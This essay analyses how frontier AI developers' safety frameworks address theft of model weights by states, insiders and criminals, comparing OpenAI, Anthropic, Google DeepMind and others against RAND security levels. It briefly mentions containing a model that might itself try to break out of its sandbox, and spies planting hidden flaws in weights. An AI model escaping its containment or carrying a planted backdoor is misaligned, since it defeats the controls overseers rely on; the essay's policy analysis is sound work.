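The safeguards that OpenAI described for malicious users wouldn't stop one who had stolen the model's weights. Those safeguards are training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, and acting against suspicious accounts, and a thief can remove or avoid all of them.

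OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, indicates how much a thief might gain by stealing it. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate a flaw can be used in an attack. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks with its normal safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, a more permissive mode for vetted defenders. The safeguards on the hosted model therefore block most of this ability, and a thief with a stolen copy could regain much of it.

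OpenAI improved its protection against theft. The system card describes encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model), controls to detect and limit the removal of weights, and teams for insider risk and threat intelligence. But it doesn't specify what class of attacker these measures should stop, and it reports no results from an attempt to steal the weights.

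Some controls aimed at the model would also hinder a human thief. OpenAI designed its network so that an attacker can't reach the internet just by taking over one workload. This works whether the attacker is Astra or a foreign hacker. It does much less against an engineer who already has permission to copy the weights, or a spy who tampers with hardware before it reaches the data centre. A state has far more opportunity to use these routes than a model confined to a sandbox.

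The system card comes closest to mentioning states when it says that OpenAI is taking extra steps to restrict access to the advanced cyber features by "high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions". Being refused access gives a government one more reason to steal the model, so a company that screens its customers should also consider whether those it refuses might try to steal it.

### Did OpenAI update its framework first?

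In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical, but it didn't. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising to "evolve" the framework. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked the framework's name to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" to codify its new practices for training.

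This alone broke no commitment, because an expectation is weaker than a promise. The 2025 framework also contains a firmer rule that if a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI followed this rule depends on what counts as specifying those safeguards and controls.

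In OpenAI's favour, it announced stricter requirements on the day it first warned about Astra and paused the work that didn't meet them. The rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, and Astra was only a possible Critical model until 1 September. But OpenAI was still defining and introducing some of the requirements during August, while other Astra work continued. The framework also calls for extra protection during development even if OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical, so the uncertainty about Astra was not a reason to wait.

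OpenAI seems to have followed the spirit of the rule, since it made a considerable sacrifice by delaying valuable training. But outsiders can't confirm that it met a Critical security standard, because the framework's appendix sets out only the High one. The controls in the August and September announcements are the nearest public substitute, but they don't include a test of how well the whole system would withstand a particular attacker.

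OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, is organised around containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company, and preventing misuse after release. In its policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require frontier developers to "secure the systems they control", a general duty like the one in its own framework.

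### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and smaller developers

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised security "to prevent hacking or exfiltration" for models too dangerous to release, but didn't specify which attackers it meant. For the most dangerous models, it said it would stop development, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect the weights as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A company could reasonably argue that stopping an intelligence service meets neither condition.

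xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a much bolder statement in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It described its security as sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Read literally, this covers every criminal gang, however capable, and every employee who isn't working for a government. Anthropic had given up promising to stop its best-placed employees three months earlier. A claim this strong needs strong evidence, such as the results of a well-funded attempt to steal the weights with an insider's help.

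Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 was more modest. For high-risk models, the company aimed to protect against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, wording close to the name of RAND's OC3 class. "Most" excludes some groups, presumably the most capable. For critical-risk models, Microsoft promised its highest level of protection but acknowledged that security practices needed more work to protect such models. It expected to need measures such as physical limits on how fast data can leave, which RAND places at SL4.

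Amazon and NVIDIA described security controls without specifying a class of outside attacker that they aimed to stop. Amazon's February 2025 framework listed measures to prevent unauthorised access to model weights, such as secure computing environments and attack exercises. NVIDIA planned to restrict access to the weights of frontier models to essential staff and apply "rigorous security protocols".

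Two smaller developers were more willing to mention states. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, based its security measures on RAND's recommendations. In its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024, it aimed to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, set out four security levels in its February 2025 framework and included state-sponsored attackers from the second level up. Both companies had far smaller security budgets than Microsoft or Amazon, so their more ambitious wording doesn't show that their defences were better.

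The table compares the developers' documents. The wording for Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, G42 and Magic dates from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have replaced it since. "None stated" means only that the developer didn't explicitly exclude anyone.

| Developer | Document and date | Attackers named | Attackers excluded | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | None in a list; the policy refers to its ASL-3 protections of 2025 | Targeted state programmes and sophisticated insiders, by reference | Existing controls as a baseline |
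| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Insiders; well-resourced non-state outsiders | None stated | Security levels based on RAND's |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | "External and internal adversaries" | None stated | General duty and controls |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Insiders | None stated | Controls |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | None | None stated | General duty |
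| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | Identity |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups; insiders | None stated | Identity and controls |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | No ranked class | None stated | Controls |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, 2025 | None | None stated | Controls |
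| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, February 2025 | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored attackers | None stated | Identity, in four levels |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, July 2024 | Non-state attackers, later states | States at first, by implication | Identity and controls |

The column of exclusions is misleading on its own. Anthropic looks worst because it stated which attackers it didn't plan to stop. A developer that lists no exclusions may have stronger defences, or may never have addressed the question in public.

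### What a theft pledge means for open-weight models

Several of these companies publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone can then download those weights, including criminals and intelligence services, so a pledge to prevent theft protects an open-weight model only until its release.

Protecting a model from theft can still matter before its release. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 15 April. A government that steals it on 20 March gets it 26 days early. This hardly matters if the model is a chatbot that writes better emails, but if it is good at finding zero-days, the government could spend those 26 days attacking systems whose owners don't yet have access to the model.

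A pledge to prevent theft matters most when an open-weight developer decides not to release a model. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would keep a model private if testing showed that it was too dangerous. But the company may learn this only late in training, when many employees could already have had access to the weights. Security added after the test can't recover a copy that someone has already stolen. An open-weight developer therefore needs to protect every new frontier model as if it might be too dangerous to release, even if it expects to release most of them.

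The files a developer publishes may also be less valuable than those it keeps. It might release a small model and keep the larger one that helped train it, or release a version trained to refuse dangerous requests and keep the version without that training. A pledge to protect unreleased weights should also cover the models kept in these cases.

Attackers might also want to change the weights instead of copying them. If a spy plants a hidden flaw in a model just before its release, the developer will distribute the flaw to everyone who downloads it. States have the skill and patience for such an operation, and a company can't repair the copies on other people's machines. Promises that cover only theft don't address this danger, but Google's latest framework also covers unauthorised modification.

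The developer of a hosted model can exclude states from its security promise by arguing that they are too hard to stop, but a developer that publishes the weights gives them to every state and must be able to justify doing so. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this by listing the release of weights as a change that can require a new safety assessment, and by calling for tests after fine-tuning if outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model. The tests should therefore measure what the model can do once someone has tried to remove its safeguards. The same tests would be equally informative about a hosted model that a thief might steal.

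## Promises to defend against states when models become more capable

Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't promise to stop most state attackers from stealing their current models, but both have said that some future models will need that protection. A complete promise has four parts: a trigger (the capability that brings the promise into force), a level of security, a deadline, and a consequence for missing it. For example, a developer could promise, "When a model can do the work of our research staff, we will protect its weights at SL4 before anyone uses it, and we will stop training until we can." Magic aims to make theft extremely difficult for states "eventually", but gives no trigger, deadline or consequence.

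Deferring defences against states can be sensible, because they are expensive and slow down research, and a model that mostly writes emails may not justify them. But the company has to foresee the capabilities that trigger its promise early enough to build the defences. If SL4 takes two years to build and the company has six months' warning, it will break its promise even if it acts in good faith.

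### ASL-4 and the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to meet its ASL-4 security standard once its models reached certain capabilities, such as dramatically accelerating AI progress or substantially helping a state's weapons programme. GovAI treats this standard as equivalent to RAND's SL4, but notes that Anthropic never clearly defined it.

The promise had no calendar date, but Anthropic had to have the protections ready before it trained or deployed a model that needed them. In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the company couldn't build the ASL-4 protections in time, it would have to pause.

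A footnote weakened this commitment. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. The old promise therefore set a severe consequence, but it left the security level undefined, and a less careful competitor could have triggered the exception at any time.

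### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic divided its response to each threshold into two columns. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do but "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace of AI development.

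Protection against states appears in the second column, at two thresholds. One is for models that could help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the other is for AI that can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at both.

For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and to advise policymakers about the most worrying threats. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" security research projects, comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, alignment assessments, stronger testing of its safeguards, and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. The research projects are meant to explore defences against "the world's best-resourced attackers", but Anthropic doesn't promise to have those defences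 working when it reaches the threshold.

The security level Anthropic recommends for automated research also seems too low for the recommendation's goal. Anthropic says a developer should be able to argue that stealing the weights wouldn't make any team, even one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 is meant to stop only OC4 operations, and a top-tier state could mount an OC5 operation if it wanted the model badly enough. Anthropic recommends "roughly" SL4, which allows for more security than that, but it doesn't say how much more.

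Anthropic does make some binding promises that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
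- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their overall protection.

A third promise covers individual protections. If a competitor adopts a significantly better one that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

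The first two situations leave a large gap between them. If two companies are about level and neither can stop a state from stealing its weights, Anthropic doesn't have to delay under either promise. A state also has the most models to steal in this situation.

### Attackers outside a safety regime

Anthropic would base the recommended security on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers and other actors inside the regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

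Suppose the United States and China agreed to hold every frontier developer in both countries to the same safety rules, and inspectors could check compliance. A Chinese company that stole an American model would then have to run it under the same rules as the American company. The theft would still cost the American company money, but it would add much less to the risk of a catastrophe. If all the strongest states joined, developers might need to defend only against criminals and weaker states.

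This works for companies but is harder to apply to intelligence agencies. A government could enforce the rules on its AI companies while its military secretly ran a stolen model that didn't follow them. So the regime would have to cover the government's own use of AI, and inspectors would need a way to find a model that the government denied having. Anthropic doesn't define "credible" or say who would decide whether an agreement meets that standard. A developer that wanted to save money could declare a weak agreement credible and drop its most expensive defences.

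For now the clause makes little difference, because no such regime exists. Every capable state is outside it, so every capable state counts.

### What Anthropic says it has built

Anthropic sets out its security goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. It describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it can change them. *Previous goals*, its archive of completed or changed goals, shows what happened to the moonshot projects.

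In February 2026 Anthropic promised to choose and begin one to three projects by 1 April. It chose two. The candidates it did not choose included a study of confidential computing for all model research, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a trial system in which nobody at the company, including researchers, would handle raw weights.

The first was a small-scale mock-up of the company's work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of what it needed, with a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September to focus on more ordinary security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

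In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the project's main aims. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also listed the necessary controls and begun putting them into use, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". But it had not focused on physical security, which was part of the original goal, and its update gave no figure for the loss of productivity. That figure would help outsiders judge how much protection against states slows a developer's work.

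The second project was a way to verify that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a working prototype and now signs all the text its models produce internally. This would help the company detect whether an intruder had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it does not stop a spy from copying one.

Anthropic had not yet met two larger goals. It aimed to make substantial progress on its comprehensive monitoring by 1 January 2027 and to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added physical security at data centres to the second goal, because it was building more of its own.

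The Risk Reports address states more directly. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), rated the risk from automated research "very low" because the company thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating such work. For that risk, the report listed monitoring the model's abilities and assessing whether it had dangerous goals, but no extra protection against theft.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the second report, describes an appendix on the security of weights. Anthropic restated there that its protections exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently met that higher bar.

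Anthropic also expected the problem to get worse. It was adding computing power at several providers, some with less mature security than others. Models were improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic blocked other ways to get at a model's abilities, such as by checking customers more carefully, stealing the weights became more attractive by comparison.

The appendix lists ten controls, including the limit on outgoing data and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six but redacted them, and the public version doesn't indicate which six. Anthropic has good reason not to show attackers its weak points, but readers can't tell whether a caveat applies to the data limit, which is probably the control that would most hinder a state.

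### Google DeepMind's SL3 and SL4

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build more capable ones.

Of these two levels, only SL4 is meant to stop most state attackers. A Google model could therefore greatly speed up AI research, and be very attractive to a government with its own AI programme, before Google recommended defences meant to stop that government. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at the point of dramatic acceleration, so on paper its standard takes effect earlier. However, Anthropic doesn't bind itself to its recommendation, while Google recommends the levels for its own models as well as for the industry.

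Google does not say when it will have SL4 ready. Its exception for security that matches competitors' also applies here, and so does its warning that the recommended levels work only if the whole field adopts them.

That warning is partly right. Suppose three developers have equally capable models and a state tries once to steal from each, with a 60 per cent chance of success against weak security and 5 per cent against strong security. If all three have weak security, the state has about a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one model. If two developers strengthen their security, the chance falls to 64 per cent, and if the third does too, it falls to 14 per cent. Most of the benefit comes when the last developer improves, which supports Google's point. But this assumes the models are equally good. If one developer has a clear lead in automated research, a state can't get an equivalent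 model elsewhere, so that developer's security is valuable even if nobody else improves theirs.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic declared its automated-research trigger met in the paperwork for selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

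The threshold had changed several times. In February it was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In version 3.4, from July, there are two ways to meet it. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, which Anthropic used in November, has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before such help.
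- It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because gains in AI compound. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total.

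It is hard to establish whether this has happened. In August, Anthropic thought the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,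 with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. A threshold of two is in the middle of that range, so whether it has been met is a matter of judgement.

Anthropic makes that judgement itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and the decisions that follow from it. METR can publish its disagreement but can't activate the threshold. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

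These promises also apply to unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model stronger than its best public one and didn't plan to release it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, this model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't think either model had crossed the threshold. But a state that wants to speed up its own AI research would be more interested in the unreleased model than in any public one.

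The table sets out the deferred promises as they stood in early December 2026, with ASL-4 for comparison.

| Promise | Trigger | Security | If the security isn't ready | Trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress; help for a state weapons programme | ASL-4, never fully defined | Pause, with an exception for competitors' conduct | Not declared while in force |
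| Anthropic, version 3.4 | New kinds of chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3 promised; roughly SL4 recommended | Disclosure | Not declared |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Automated research | Research projects and monitoring promised; roughly SL4 recommended | Disclosure; delay only in certain competitive situations | Yes, November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Substantial acceleration of AI research | SL3 recommended | Google judges whether the risk is acceptable | None announced, as far as is publicly known |
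| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Automation of AI research | SL4 recommended | Google judges whether the risk is acceptable | None announced, as far as is publicly known |

OpenAI's Astra also crossed a threshold in 2026, the Critical one for cyberattacks, but OpenAI's published policy doesn't tie that threshold to defence against states.

Anthropic has therefore reached the point at which it recommends that developers be able to show that even a top-tier state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing their weights. Three months earlier, it had said that no developer could stop such attackers. In its roadmap, Anthropic had said that its systems could plausibly reach this level "as soon as early 2027", by which time it expected to have met most of its goals. The declaration came seven weeks before the deadline for comprehensive monitoring and almost eight months before the deadline for the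 broader security improvements.

This doesn't seem to oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic would need either clear evidence that no competitor was close, which is hard to get when companies keep their research speed secret, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, which is unlikely if none of them can stop a state. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model at all. The declaration concerns the company's rate of progress, and on 9 November Anthropic said it didn't consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The promise about a clear lead also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so whether it applies depends partly on Anthropic's forecasts, which it hasn't published. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating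 the implications" and would report further.

### GovAI's judgement of the change

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, at first viewed it rather negatively. They worried mainly that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice from Anthropic, and it might have pushed governments to act. They doubted that a report in which Anthropic admitted high risk but defended deployment would have the same effect.

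They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new reports, and that Anthropic would largely be evaluating itself. They thought Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability. They also argued that if only regulation can solve a collective-action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

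After studying the policy more closely, Williams and Freund came to see the change more positively, particularly because they thought the Risk Reports and the roadmap made Anthropic more transparent and helped make up for what it had dropped. The reports cover unreleased models, and the roadmap sets out concrete steps, whereas Anthropic had never explained in any detail how it would reach ASL-4. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

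They worried less than some other critics about losing the promise to pause, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the promise had always included an exception for competitors' conduct. Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot, so that it could use the exception. They thought it better for the company to be honest about such constraints than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow.

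Events since then support both sides. Williams and Freund reported Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold met, because a declaration could force it to stop work. Nine months after the change, Anthropic declared its most serious threshold met, based on a forecast. It also publicly admitted that it couldn't stop the most capable attackers. It might have done neither if it would have had to pause work as a result.

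But the declaration was easier to make because it required so little of Anthropic. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to protect its weights from states, stop, or publicly invoke its exception. Under version 3.4, it has to carry out its own plan and report on it. Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 and to delay in some situations, so Zvi Mowshowitz was too sweeping when he read the new policy as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. His description is close to right about protection from states.

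## The argument that companies cannot be expected to stop state attackers

By the time Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met in November 2026, it had already said that no developer could stop the most capable attackers. If so, it seems harsh to blame a company for leaving those attackers out of its promises. The case for leaving them out combines five premises:

- **Feasibility:** Nobody can reach the highest level of security today.
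- **Responsibility:** Defence against foreign states is a job for governments, which have the intelligence it requires.
- **Small added harm:** A state can already do most of what a stolen model would help it do.
- **Collective action:** One secure company changes little if a state can rob another.
- **Cost:** Strict security slows research.

Few people defend all five premises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, has argued for the ones about feasibility, collective action and cost. He speaks for himself, not the company, but he has a large financial interest in it because his wife is its president and a co-founder.

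### Feasibility: whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching that level would probably require help from the national security community. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Organisations that invested heavily in security have still suffered severe breaches. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft.

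Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would need protection from state-backed programmes within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect was similar. When he helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023, he already thought that protecting weights from states was unachievable if powerful AI came very soon, but he thought it worth agreeing on the goal and starting work.

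A commenter below the post, who accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, agreed with him on this point. The commenter recalled telling Anthropic's employees for years that they could not keep state hackers out, and said they replied that the company was on track. Anthropic was also optimistic in its published policy. In May 2025, it described its required safeguards, which included the ASL-4 standard, as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

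The RAND sentence that Karnofsky quotes in support of his view is about SL5, the level meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The ASL-4 standard that Anthropic dropped was closer to SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. RAND described confidential computing, one of the main SL4 measures, as feasible in the near term, though not ready for production use in mid-2024. So Karnofsky's claim about ordinary state operations is based mostly on his own judgement of how long the work would take and how much it would disrupt the company.

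"Not possible" is also a weaker claim than it seems. RAND excluded from its SL5 benchmark any measure that would require novel research or might not work. The missing measures are mostly things that someone has to develop or build, such as specialised hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy its weights.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, one of the RAND report's authors, proposes a US government programme to build them, lasting two to three years. The White House would coordinate the defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies. The programme would cover five areas: software, hardware, staff, facilities, and security operations such as testing and intelligence sharing. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA) would give developers better techniques for auditing their code, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways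 to replace insecure software without changing what it does.

The data centres are the most expensive part. Nevo would start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch, and then full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A pilot site could also host a model in an emergency, if its developer realised only after training that the model was too important to lose.

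The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for a similar date. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on work that has to start years earlier:

- **Buildings:** Anyone handling the weights would work in windowless rooms built to the US intelligence community's rules, with shielding that blocks radio signals. It is hard to add this to a finished building.
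- **Chips:** The processors would decrypt the weights only inside themselves, so that an attacker who controlled the rest of the computer still couldn't read them. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and a developer has to approach them while they are still designing the chip.
- **People:** Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter these rooms unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. A company needs time to build up the vetting, monitoring and legal expertise for this.

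The draft also leaves three large questions open: whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state. If the links can't, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several data centres.

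Other estimates are less hopeful. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, suggested that SL5 could take five years of research and development. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the task force's leaders, said that the work needed to happen within one to two years and was probably already about three years late.

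None of these timelines really contradicts Karnofsky, since even if the task force succeeds, SL5 will arrive roughly two to three years after he wrote. But the long build time is a good excuse only for a developer that has begun the work. A developer that never starts a three-year measure could truthfully say every year that it was infeasible. RAND advised organisations that need high security within a few years to begin the slow measures at once, alongside the easier ones. Anthropic's trial of isolated working environments counts in its favour, but the company left physical security out of that trial, and buildings are among the slowest things to change.

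Karnofsky replies that an unreachable target doesn't motivate anyone. He found the ASL-4 goals "daunting and abstract". As he saw it, Anthropic could either attempt long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, in which someone trying to beat their personal best will run faster than someone trying to set a world record. This is a good reason not to promise SL5 by next year. But a developer could still commit to steps within its reach, such as signing a contract for a shielded building by a set date.

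### Responsibility: whether defence against states is the government's job

No one expects an ordinary business to defend itself against a foreign army, and US rules excuse even nuclear power plants from defending against enemy states. An AI developer might argue by analogy that it should keep criminals out and leave defense against foreign intelligence services to its government.

Most people who study the problem hold a weaker view, that companies need the government's help. Thiergart applied this view only to SL5, which she thought would require industry and government to work together, "unlike security level four and below". On this view, needing the government's help with SL5 is no reason for companies to neglect defenses against the standard state operations that SL4 is meant to stop.

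Governments do have information about attackers, and realistic ways to test defences, that a company can't easily get. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies linked six China-based firms to campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A developer sees only the traffic to its own model, so it would struggle to recognise a campaign against the whole industry. To test defences, Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command to attack developers' systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and deception, because commercial testers can't replicate the most advanced state techniques.

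The government's existing methods don't always suit AI companies, though. The SL5 draft calls its vetting tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of a government security clearance. Thiergart thinks the actual clearance process is too slow for the AI industry, and she points out that many of the industry's technical staff, perhaps including some in critical positions, aren't US citizens.

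The main objection to the premise is that government help works only if the company has security controls of its own. An intelligence agency can warn a developer that one of its engineers is meeting a foreign spy, but the developer decides how much that engineer can copy, whether a colleague has to approve it and whether it sets off an alarm. The developer also creates the risk by building something that states want to steal, and it makes money from doing so.

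Some former officials reject the idea that companies can leave defence against state attackers to the government. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do much more and that someone should require them to, according to a Financial Times report of 4 December summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The companies seem to accept at least part of this responsibility. OpenAI has reportedly been hiring from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

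A developer that relies on a government for its defence also needs some protection against that government. If the government owns the data centre, it controls physical access to the models. RAND's estimates mostly assume that the thief is a foreign state, but RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

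### Small added harm: whether a state gains anything from the theft

If a stolen model wouldn't help a state do anything new, spending heavily to stop that state from stealing it makes little sense. This was Anthropic's reason for excluding targeted state programmes from its ASL-3 standard, and it is fairly convincing for biological weapons.

Contrary to the premise, a state that can steal a frontier model often can't build its own. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A country like that may be very good at breaking into foreign companies but have far less money and far fewer chips and researchers than it would need to train a frontier model. It could gain more from a theft than the United States or China would, because it starts from further behind.

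Even the most capable states may gain from using US AI models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on an article by Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, which could speed up both the discovery of software flaws and their use as weapons. This is weak evidence about what his own hackers would gain, because he was writing in an official journal, where he had reason to emphasise foreign threats, and he didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China. But an intelligence service that sees a model as a serious danger in American hands would probably also expect to find it useful.

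The premise also covers only theft. A state that already has an equally good model gains little by copying a rival's, but it may gain a lot by sabotaging it. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply as AI begins to automate AI research, because a developer that loses even a few weeks at that point might never catch up. The sabotage could be subtle, such as a change that makes a model slightly worse at research without anyone noticing. A developer that leaves states out of scope because they don't need its weights may therefore be unprotected against states that want to alter those weights.

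The premise gets weaker as models improve, which is why Anthropic's old policy called for protection against states at its higher thresholds. A company that relies on it has to retest it for each new model and kind of harm.

### Collective action: whether one secure company makes a difference

Karnofsky stated this premise most clearly in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He thought that if ten companies had similarly capable models, making one or even three of the companies impossible to steal from would bring hardly any safety benefit, because a state that couldn't steal from one company would steal from another.

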